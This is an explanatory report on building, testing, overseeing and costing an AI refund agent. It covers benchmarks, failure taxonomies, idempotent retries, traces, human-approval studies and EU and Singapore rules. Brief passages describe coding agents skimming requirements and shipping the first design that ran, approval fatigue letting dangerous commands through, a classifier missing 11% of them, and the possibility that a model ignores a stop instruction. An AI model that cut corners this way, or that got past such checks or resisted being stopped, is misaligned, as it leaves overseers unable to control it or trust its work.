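Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, created the τ-bench family of tests, which uses pass^k. In each test, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a policy and uses tools that change a database. When the first version came out in June 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the airline and retail tasks, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Sierra reports that by 2026 the best text agents succeeded about 85% of the time on the first try. Voice agents improved from 30% to 67% in about eight months.

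Performance is much worse when the agent has to find the policy itself. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on banking tasks that depend on about 700 linked documents. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of them on the first try, and its pass^4 was 9.3%, according to Sierra. After one success, there was therefore only about a 36% chance that the next three attempts at the same task would all succeed. Finding documents was only part of the difficulty, because the success rate reached only about 40% even when the agent was given the right ones. By May the best first-try score had risen to 37.4%. The strongest models have changed since then, so current systems probably score higher.

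The refund assistant has one short policy, so the older retail tasks match it more closely. A bank or insurer with hundreds of internal documents should expect results more like those on the banking tasks.

### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) include consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability in a broader study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed the dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, divided them into 12 measures, and applied these to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

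| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Still low; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, reworded each request five ways | Most models coped with faults and formats; sensitivity to wording varied widely |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Confidence now matches average success better, but often fails to separate right answers from wrong ones |
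| Safety | Had a model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

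Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Among the 13 agents with airline results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, one solved 73.8% of tasks with a consistency of 0.46, and another solved 59.2% with a consistency of 0.65. The page may predate a correction to the consistency formula, so the exact consistency scores are uncertain.

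The finding that accuracy and reliability can diverge is convincing. It is harder to judge how far reliability lags, because the overall score depends on how the researchers chose and weighted its parts, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. They also used only one agent design per test. They left safety out of the overall score because an average of mostly harmless actions could hide a catastrophic one. That choice makes sense for payments too.

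For the shop, the most useful result may be how sensitive the assistant is to wording. If it approves "my kettle arrived cracked", it should also approve "the kettle was broken when I opened the box".

### How multi-agent systems fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) built the best-known classification of failures in systems with several agents, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy or MAST. In an early version, expert annotators read the traces of five open-source systems on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). They identified 14 ways to fail. The analysis later grew to more than 200 traces from seven systems, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives these shares of the failures:

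| Category | Share | Example from the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.77% | The instructions never say what to do about a partly refunded order |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | The policy agent finds a deadline but doesn't pass it on |
| Checking the result | 21.30% | The last agent approves the letter without looking at the order |

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that the dataset has since grown to 1,642 traces, labeled by a language model. The shares above come from the earlier, smaller set. They describe how failures divided among causes in research systems built on older models, so they don't measure how likely a company's system is to fail.

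*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone won't remove all these failures. This conclusion is most plausible for the first category, since no model can follow a rule it wasn't given. Failures from forgetting or ignoring an instruction should become rarer with stronger models.

The classification also assumes that the agents belong to one system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise when agents work for different parties and keep information private, as the shop's and the courier's agents would. For example, one agent may never discover that the other can do the job.

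A single agent can misunderstand a case too. In tests by Ritchie and colleagues, GPT-5 had to identify support tickets that were really returns. It retrieved a ticket from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's unauthorised purchase, but didn't recognise it as a return, although the message said the package had arrived. Even the best model tested, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the 150 tasks in December 2025.

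### When tools fail

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports how often tool calls failed when Claude Code ran on two mid-sized open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, with reasoning on or off.

| Work | Gemma, reasoning | Gemma, no reasoning | Qwen, reasoning | Qwen, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis: editing files | 11.7% | 95.4% | 16.4% | 11.3% |
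| Data analysis: running commands | 28.4% | 5.7% | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| Software engineering: editing files | 37.2% | 77.8% | 1.5% | Not listed |
| Software engineering: running commands | 30.7% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 7.9% |

An agent can still complete a task after a failed call by reading the error and trying something else. The 95.4% is the result when the agent doesn't do this. Without reasoning, Gemma attempted 2,757 edits on the data tasks, and nearly all failed. It kept trying similar edits, averaging 109 rounds per task compared with 18 with reasoning, and once reached 786 rounds.

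Failed runs also tend to use more tokens than successful ones. With the much stronger GPT-5.5, they used 27.5% more on one set of tasks and 20.2% more on another. Harder tasks probably explain part of this, but a stuck agent still costs money without producing a result.

### When people step in

In benchmarks, agents usually work without human input until they finish, whereas at work people correct them. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests (proposed code changes) that GitHub's Copilot agent wrote in 1,602 public repositories between August and November 2025. The study counted an intervention when a developer sent Copilot a comment that started more work.

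The agent finished the job alone in about 1,690 cases, or 22% of the total. Nobody intervened in 58% of cases, but developers accepted only 62% of the resulting changes, and they had added their own code to 38% of the ones they accepted.

When developers intervened, they accepted 78% of the changes, after a median of two rounds of feedback. The intervention may not have caused the higher acceptance rate, since developers may not bother to correct a hopeless attempt. The agent usually took far fewer steps after the first correction, an average of 20 compared with 41 before it. Later corrections changed the number very little.

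Sohail and colleagues also read 20 cases closely. Most commonly, people intervened to propose a different design or add a requirement missing from the original request. Much of the human work was therefore specifying what to build, which a better model could only partly have done itself. In one case, the developer assigned the same task to Copilot three times, and it made the same naming mistake every time, even after the developer had rewritten the task's title to prevent it.

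### Testing the refund assistant

A test program for the shop could go in this order:

1. **Collect real cases.** The shop takes a few hundred past requests, removes personal details, and has experienced employees agree on the right outcome for each. The set should include late claims, partial refunds, angry messages and attempts at fraud.
2. **Check each part.** Developers test whether the first call identifies the problem, whether the lookups fetch the right records, and whether the payment code rejects an excessive amount. When the whole assistant later fails, these tests help locate the fault.
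3. **Check the end state.** The assistant runs against copies of the order database and payment service. Afterwards, code confirms that there is exactly one refund for the right amount, or none, and that the letter gives the same amount.
4. **Repeat the runs.** Each case runs at least five times, and some run with reworded messages. The shop records both average success and pass^k.
5. **Inject faults.** Developers make the order lookup time out, return nothing or return a damaged record. The most important fault to simulate is a payment that goes through although its confirmation never arrives.
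6. **Release it gradually.** At first the assistant only recommends decisions, which the shop compares with those of employees. It then handles a small share of low-value refunds.
7. **Retest after every change.** This includes a new prompt, tool description, policy or model. Failures from live use join the test set.

The end-state check is the most informative because it doesn't rely on what the assistant claims to have done. Code can usually perform it. In 96 of the 97 τ-bench banking tasks, code compares the final database with the expected one, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026). But an assistant can reach the right end state by luck, for instance by approving a valid refund without reading the policy, so the shop should also check the trace for required steps.

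A test's reference answers can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Someone should read the failed cases before changing the assistant to pass them.

A test with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If 300 different cases produce no wrong payments, the true rate could still be about 1%. This upper limit comes from a standard rule, which divides 3 by the number of cases. Running 60 cases five times each also produces 300 results, but it is weaker evidence because runs of the same case tend to succeed or fail together.

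Developers are tempted to skip much of this work, and AI systems that build agents can skip it too. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build customer-service agents for a simulated client. The coding agents skimmed the client's records, asked the client almost nothing, and delivered the first design that ran.

### Where a model fails as a judge

Some outputs, such as a letter that should be polite and clear, have no single right answer that code can check against. Companies often have another model grade these, because people are slower and cost more. Ritchie and colleagues used a model to grade all their tasks against detailed criteria written by people.

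A judge can assess only what is in its input. If it gets the letter "We have refunded $40" without the payment record, it can't check whether the refund was made. It may also misread a case the same way the assistant did, especially if both use the same model, and approve the resulting decision. If the criteria are vague, such as "handled well", it may apply different standards in different runs.

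A judge can also overstate the error rate when errors are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 refund decisions are wrong, and the judge grades 95% of both the right and the wrong decisions correctly. It catches 19 of the 20 errors but also flags 49 of the 980 correct decisions. The shop would see an error rate of 6.8% instead of 2%, and most of the flagged decisions would be correct. Before relying on a judge, the shop should have employees grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, then count both the errors it misses and the correct decisions it flags.

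Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation that they used a model to judge safety. For the refund, code should check the amounts and dates, and a model can grade the letter's tone.

### Checking between steps

Testing finds faults before release, but in live use the software also has to stop an error before the next step builds on it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which later steps gave a confident probability without checking that earlier steps had found any real evidence.

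After each model call in the refund process, code can check the output against something outside the model. For example, the decision should name a clause of the policy, and the code can confirm that the clause exists and that the purchase date falls within its deadline. These checks take little compute, but they don't establish whether the clause covers a cracked kettle.

If a check fails, the software should let the model try again once or twice and then pass the case to an employee.

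### Retrying without paying twice

Retries work best on temporary faults. If a lookup fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, three attempts will all fail only about once in 8,000 requests. The software should wait longer before each new attempt and add a small random delay so that many requests don't retry at once. Retrying is pointless for a permanent error, such as an order number that doesn't exist, and it often doesn't fix mistakes a model makes repeatedly, as Copilot's naming error showed.

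Every retry needs a limit, and so does the whole run. Limits at different levels multiply. If the payment code tries a request three times, the tool calls that code three times and the agent calls the tool three times, one refund can produce 27 payment requests. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a collection of 63 incidents in live systems that includes runaway loops and retries without limits.

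A retry is dangerous when the first attempt may have worked. If the shop's software requests a refund and the connection drops, the software can't tell whether the payment service received the request. Trying again might pay the customer twice, while giving up might leave them unpaid. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognise a repeated request:

1. Before the first attempt, ordinary code creates a key for this particular refund and saves it with the amount.
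2. The software sends the key with the payment request.
3. The payment service stores the key and the result together when it pays.
4. If no answer arrives, the software sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service finds the key and returns the earlier result without paying again. If it has no record of the key, it makes the payment.

The key must stay the same across retries, so a model shouldn't generate it. The order number alone isn't enough to identify a refund, because a customer may be owed two separate refunds on one order. The rule that refunds can't exceed the price paid would block a second full refund of a $40 kettle, but it would still allow the software to pay a $10 partial refund twice.

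If the payment service doesn't support such keys, the software should look for an existing refund before trying again. This is less safe, since the first request may still be on its way.

### Saving progress and undoing mistakes

Long tasks also need saved progress, so that a crash doesn't send them back to the beginning. The software records each completed step and its result in a database that survives a restart. If the refund assistant crashed just before call 8 without saved results, it would have to process the first seven calls' 84,000 input tokens again. With saved results, it can go straight to call 8 and process only that call's 20,000 input tokens.

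The software should save a record before and after it makes the payment. If only the first record exists after a restart, the payment may have gone through, and the software can repeat the request safely with the saved key. It should also fetch anything that could have changed while the assistant was down, since an employee might have refunded the kettle by hand.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It works well for changes inside the shop's own database, which can group updates so that either all of them take effect or none do. It also works for the assistant itself if the shop stores the prompts, tool descriptions, code and model version together and can restore them as a set.

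Payments and emails are harder to undo. After a mistaken refund, the shop can only ask the customer to return the money or accept a new charge, and it can correct a mistaken email only by sending another. The assistant should therefore do everything reversible first. For the refund, the final check should come before the payment. The assistant decides on the refund, drafts the letter, checks both against the order and policy, and only then pays. It can send the letter once the payment service confirms the refund.

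## Keeping people in control and assigning responsibility

Many companies approve AI models through a committee that reads the maker's safety documents, checks where the data goes and adds the model to a list. This isn't enough for the refund assistant, because a model that can do nothing worse than write a bad letter in one system may be able to pay out money in another.

### Why a model's approval doesn't cover the system

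Each part developers add changes what a mistake can do. Without tools, a model that misreads the refund policy writes a wrong sentence. If it can read orders, it may reveal another customer's address, and if it can issue refunds, the same misreading costs money. Memory saved between sessions can cause errors much later. If an employee makes an exception for one customer's late claim, the assistant might apply the saved note to everyone weeks afterward. Parts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, as with the private data, untrusted text and outgoing channel described earlier.

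Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents and found that a system's design also affects how well a model works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that an agent's autonomy depends on the model, the product and the user, so tests before release can't fully measure it.

The shop should therefore approve one specific configuration: the model version, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and any other agents involved. For each part, someone should work out the worst result of a wrong output, who would notice it and how to undo it. Changing any part reopens the approval, but the amount of review can vary. Rewording a greeting may only require rerunning the tests, while adding a tool that can spend money requires a full review.

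### An identity for each agent

The refund assistant should have its own account at the payment service, separate from the accounts employees and other agents use. If they all share one key, the payment records show only that the shop paid, and cancelling the key after a fault stops every system that uses it. Each agent also needs a named employee who approves its permissions and receives its alerts. Otherwise the agent may keep running with all its permissions after the person who set it up has left.

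An account identifies the agent but not the person it is working for, so each request to another system should carry both identities. With A2A, the shop would have to add the person's identity itself. If the assistant gives part of a task to a second agent, that agent should get no more access than the assistant has. The shop can limit access further by issuing a credential that works for one order and expires after ten minutes.

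### What a usable trace contains

A trace should let someone who wasn't there work out who asked for the refund, what information the assistant had, which rule allowed the payment and whether the payment went through. The invented trace below follows the safer order of steps, with the final check before the payment. Every line has the same request number, R-2071.

| Time | Who or what acted | What the trace records |
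|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Customer 5518, logged in | The full message; order 40718823 selected |
| 10:02:14 | Reading model | Model version, host and prompt version; output "damaged on arrival" |
| 10:02:15 | Order lookup | Kettle, $40, delivered November 24; no earlier refunds |
| 10:02:15 | Policy lookup | Policy version 7 |
| 10:02:19 | Decision model | Model and prompt versions; "refund", citing clause 3 |
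| 10:02:23 | Letter-writing model | Model and prompt versions; draft letter |
| 10:02:27 | Final checks | Owner, amount and deadline passed in code; a model found that the letter matched the decision |
| 10:02:27 | Alert rule 9 | Customer's third damage claim this year; payment held |
| 10:06:40 | Employee 12 | Approved $40 to the original card, after seeing the order record and a photograph |
| 10:06:41 | Payment code, using the assistant's account | Idempotency key, amount, payment number and confirmation |
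| 10:06:42 | Email service | Final letter, sent to the address on file |

The version numbers let the shop repeat the run later. Without them, an investigator might check the run against the current policy and conclude that the assistant broke a rule that didn't exist at the time. The decision model's reasons are less reliable than the other entries because the model generated them, and they may not match what led to its answer. The trace is much better evidence of what the model received and what the software did next than of why the model answered as it did.

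A full trace need not take much storage. The eight-call version processes and generates 106,400 tokens, but most are repeats. The shop can save just the opening context, each addition and the last output, a total of 20,300 tokens, and rebuild any call's context from them.

The shop can't rely on its model provider to keep this record. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests to its developer interface into one agent's session, and it can't see what a customer's software does afterwards. Ordinary code should write the trace to a store that the agent can't edit. Because the trace contains customers' messages and purchases, the shop should limit who can read it and set a date for deleting it.

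### How carefully people approve

The next safeguard is for a person to approve an action before it happens. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from coding, where agents often ask permission to run a command.

Anthropic found that people rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

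That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Interruptions also don't always indicate oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works better for code than for refunds, because a developer can usually discard a bad edit, while a payment goes through before anyone can react.

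Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its developer interface. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes were probably hardest to spot.

Asking users for permission also doesn't ensure that they check what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether users would catch a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.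 Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

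The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A full comparison also needs the rate of false alarms. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests make people careless, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

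Even with these limits, a fall from 17% to 5% within one session is strong evidence that frequent requests wear people down. Users also avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

### Approving everything or supervising by exception

The case for requiring approval of every action is strongest when actions are few, expensive and hard to undo. Approval comes before any harm, while an alert may come after it. Approval also doesn't require anyone to predict which actions will be dangerous, and it leaves a named person responsible. A new system has no record of live use to help the shop choose exceptions, so the shop has good reason to require approval for every refund in the first weeks.

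Supervising by exception means letting routine actions through and sending a person only those that meet certain conditions, which gives people time to examine them. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, so someone who approved every call would see about 125 for each one that seemed irreversible. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since its agents are more useful when they don't have to wait for approval.

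The trade-off for the shop depends on how long an employee spends on each check. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 refund decisions a day and 20 are wrong. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each decision might catch 14% of the errors, as in the coding study, while one who spends four minutes might catch 80%. Suppose also that simple rules, such as flagging high amounts or repeated claims, pick out 60 cases that include 14 of the 20 errors.

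| Method | Cases reviewed | Staff time per day | Errors caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval of everything | 1,000 | 8 hours | 3 |
| Careful review of everything | 1,000 | 67 hours | 16 |
| Careful review of selected cases | 60 | 4 hours | 11 |

Careful review of everything catches the most errors, but it would take eight or nine full-time employees. Careful review of selected cases does better than quick approval as long as the rules pick out at least four of the 20 errors. It still lets through every error that the rules miss, so the shop should also review a random sample of the other cases.

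People may also pay more attention when they approve something larger than a single step. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about preferences, not danger, but they show that users were reading the plans. The shop should therefore ask for one decision on the whole refund, not separate approvals for the lookup, the payment and the email.

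An approval should apply to one order, amount and payee, and the software should cancel it if any of them changes. If nobody responds, the payment should stay on hold. The shop can test its reviewers the way Anthropic tested its recruits, by occasionally adding a wrong refund to the queue with the payment disabled and recording whether anyone refuses it. If reviewers rarely refuse these refunds, the approval step isn't protecting the shop.

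The assistant can also ask for help when no rule requires it. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. Such questions are useful to the shop, but they are a poor replacement for fixed rules because a model that has confidently misread the policy is unlikely to ask about it.

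### Alerts, stopping and review afterwards

Automatic alerts are meant to catch problems that no single case reveals. The shop would benefit from alerts for a sudden rise in refunds, the same tool call repeated many times, and a letter that states a different amount from the payment. Each alert should go to someone with the authority to act on it. The shop should also trigger alerts on purpose occasionally, because when none arrive, staff can't tell whether nothing is wrong or the alerts are broken.

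When an alert is serious, someone has to be able to stop the assistant from outside the model, because the model may not follow an instruction to stop and other software may already have queued a payment. The shop can disable the assistant's account at the payment service, block new runs and clear the queue. If each tool has its own switch, the assistant can keep answering questions while refunds are off.

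Response time matters because software repeats its mistakes quickly. At 360 requests an hour, a fault that approved every $40 claim could pay out 90 refunds, or $3,600, in the 15 minutes it might take an employee to respond. Some alerts should therefore stop payments automatically, then call an employee.

In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US government's standards institute (NIST) and two of its security agencies (NSA and CISA) cover the same stages for much more powerful agents. Their ten voluntary practices include checking that the monitors work, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and confirming that containment holds before restarting. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The shop would need to save the traces,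 find out which payments went through and repeat the test that failed before restarting its assistant.

Later reviews should cover refusals as well as payments. Approval and payment alerts don't help a customer whose valid claim the assistant refused, because no money moved. The shop can have employees read a weekly sample of refusals, and every refusal letter should explain how to reach a person.

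### Who answers for a failed refund

The refund assistant may involve five companies, each with control over different parts:

| Company | What it controls | A fault that could start there |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model and its updates | An update makes the model misread dates |
| Gateway | Which host receives each call | It sends calls to a host the shop never tested |
| Tool supplier | The payment service | It changes how the service reads amounts |
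| Integrator, the firm that builds the assistant | Prompts, code and checks | It leaves out a check on the payment |
| Deployer, here the shop | The policy, permissions and staff | It ignores an alert |

Real failures often involve several parties. Suppose an update switches the payment service from reading amounts in cents to reading them in dollars. The assistant approves a refund of 4,000 cents for the kettle, the shop's code confirms that this is no more than the price paid, and the service pays $4,000. The model did nothing wrong, but the supplier may have announced the change badly, the integrator may have failed to pin the version, and the shop may have skipped its tests. The trace can show that 4,000 was sent and $4,000 was paid, but contracts and the law determine who bears the loss.

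The customer usually has a contract only with the shop, and the shop can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a small claim about a chatbot that only gave information. But a company that is responsible for what its assistant says about refunds should presumably also be responsible for the refunds the assistant issues.

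Suppliers can sometimes be sued too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the maker of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The court didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

In the EU, new product liability rules treat software as a product if it goes on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so they wouldn't help a shop that had paid out too much. For losses like that, the shop's contracts with its suppliers matter most. The shop should ask each supplier for notice of changes, access to relevant logs and help with investigations, and should check whether the supplier has capped what it would pay.

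### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whether or not anyone has been harmed. It distinguishes models from the systems built on them, and providers from deployers. Broadly, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that the provider of an agent and the provider of its model may be different companies with different obligations.

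A model maker's compliance therefore doesn't cover the shop's assistant, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* also points out. If the shop builds the assistant and launches it under its own name, it may be both provider and deployer. If it uses an integrator's finished product, the integrator is normally the provider and the shop the deployer.

Most of the detailed rules on oversight apply only to high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

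| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | In force since February 2025 |
| Document general-purpose models | Model providers | In force since August 2025 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | System providers | In force since August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content | System providers | In force; systems already on the market had until December 2 |
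| Support staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Logs, human oversight and supply-chain duties | Companies involved in high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

The December 2027 date covers high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. The August 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The delay was partly because technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

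An ordinary refund assistant is very unlikely to be high-risk. It doesn't resemble the examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, which include scoring exams, sorting job applications and denying people loans. The shop still has to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the Commission's guidelines apply this rule to agents and require the notice by the first interaction.

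The position would change if the shop had the assistant judge which customers could pay in instalments, since that is a form of credit scoring. From December 2027, several articles of the Act would then matter:

- **Logs.** Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
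- **Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose people with the training and authority to do this.
- **Supply chain.** Article 25 makes a company the provider if it turns someone else's system into a high-risk one. The original provider then has to supply documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

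Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so supervising by exception can comply if the people in charge can intervene in practice. Given the evidence on habitual approval, a reviewer who clicks through hundreds of requests might be weaker evidence of compliance than one who examines a few.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its models, tools and components, covering the information and access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking these supply-chain rules. The requirement exempts free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so it might not cover an open-source gateway library such as LiteLLM, even though the attacks on LiteLLM showed how much damage such a component can do.

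The delay also leaves a gap for high-risk systems already in use when the rules start. They will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies an incentive to launch early and then change little, which would be a poor way to run an agent whose faults become clear only in use.

### Singapore's guidance and NIST's standards

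In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced a framework written specifically for companies that deploy agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). It advises companies to assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. To do the first two, companies restrict an agent's autonomy, tools and data, and choose significant checkpoints that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*.

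Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a May update that added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents from other companies and automation bias. The framework is guidance and isn't legally binding, but it applies to an everyday refund assistant, which the EU's detailed rules on oversight don't cover.

On the technical side, NIST launched an initiative in February 2026 on standards for agents, covering identity, security and how agents work together (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes a related NIST concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions, as well as sessions to collect views from finance, health care and education. In October, NIST published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets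 for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series.

Shared standards would help most when a task involves systems controlled by different companies. The shop can design its own accounts and traces today, but it can't make the courier's agent recognise the customer's identity or record the same request number. Singapore's framework can call for both companies to keep records, and a technical standard could make those records easier to match.

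### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent also needs information from its developer, but often can't get it. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries (56%).

Only four of the 30 AI agents studied had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Of the same 30, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 showed no evidence of testing by an outside party, according to the summary in *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (Liarokapis, 2026). A safety report on the underlying model doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't cover the tools, memory and permissions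 that the developer added.

The shortage matters more for agents that leave people little chance to step in. On the AI Agent Index's five-level scale of autonomy, chat agents were at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business agents were at levels 1 to 2 during design and 3 to 5 once deployed. A buyer may therefore see much closer supervision in a careful demonstration than the product will have in use.

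The Index measures disclosure, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test. Some developers may share results privately with large customers. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, so some errors may remain. The entries describe agents from around the end of 2025.

A small shop has little power to make a large developer publish more, but it can ask for the results of tests on the exact product it is buying, with the same tools and permissions switched on. If the developer has none, the shop will have to run those tests itself before it gives the agent access to payments.

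## Pricing, budgets and whether a deployment pays

A refund assistant pays if it handles a case for less than the best alternative would cost. The sum is

cost per case = running cost + review cost + (chance of failure × cost of repair).

With a prefix cache, the model calls for one refund cost about $0.12. Suppose 15% of cases fail, which is what eight steps that each succeed 98% of the time would produce. An employee who earns $30 an hour needs eight minutes to put each failure right, so a repair costs $4. Before any review, a case costs

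$0.12 + 0.15 × $4 = $0.72.

Failures account for five-sixths of the cost. Halving the token bill would save six cents, the same as cutting the failure rate from 15% to 13.5%.

A stronger model is therefore often worth its price. If it costs three times as much, the shop pays an extra 24 cents per case and breaks even if the failure rate drops by six percentage points. If the stronger model halves the failure rate to 7.5%, the cost per case falls to $0.66.

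### Errors that nobody notices

The $0.72 figure holds only if someone notices every failure. Suppose instead that 13% of cases fail visibly and go to an employee, while in another 2% the assistant makes a wrong decision that nobody catches. Each uncaught error costs the shop $40, the price of the kettle. The cost per case then doubles to $1.44, and more than half of it comes from the uncaught errors.

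The next table compares several ways of handling refunds. A person takes six minutes to do the whole job, or four minutes with a draft letter from a single completion, and makes an unnoticed mistake in 1% of cases. The review times and catch rates for quick approval, careful review and review of selected cases are the same as those used earlier.

| Method | Model | Staff time on every case or on review | Repairs | Unnoticed errors | Total |
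|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person does everything | – | $3.00 | – | $0.40 | $3.40 |
| Single completion, person finishes | $0.02 | $2.00 | – | $0.40 | $2.42 |
| Assistant, no review | $0.12 | – | $0.52 | $0.80 | $1.44 |
| Assistant, quick approval of everything | $0.12 | $0.25 | $0.53 | $0.68 | $1.58 |
| Assistant, careful review of selected cases | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.56 | $0.36 | $1.16 |
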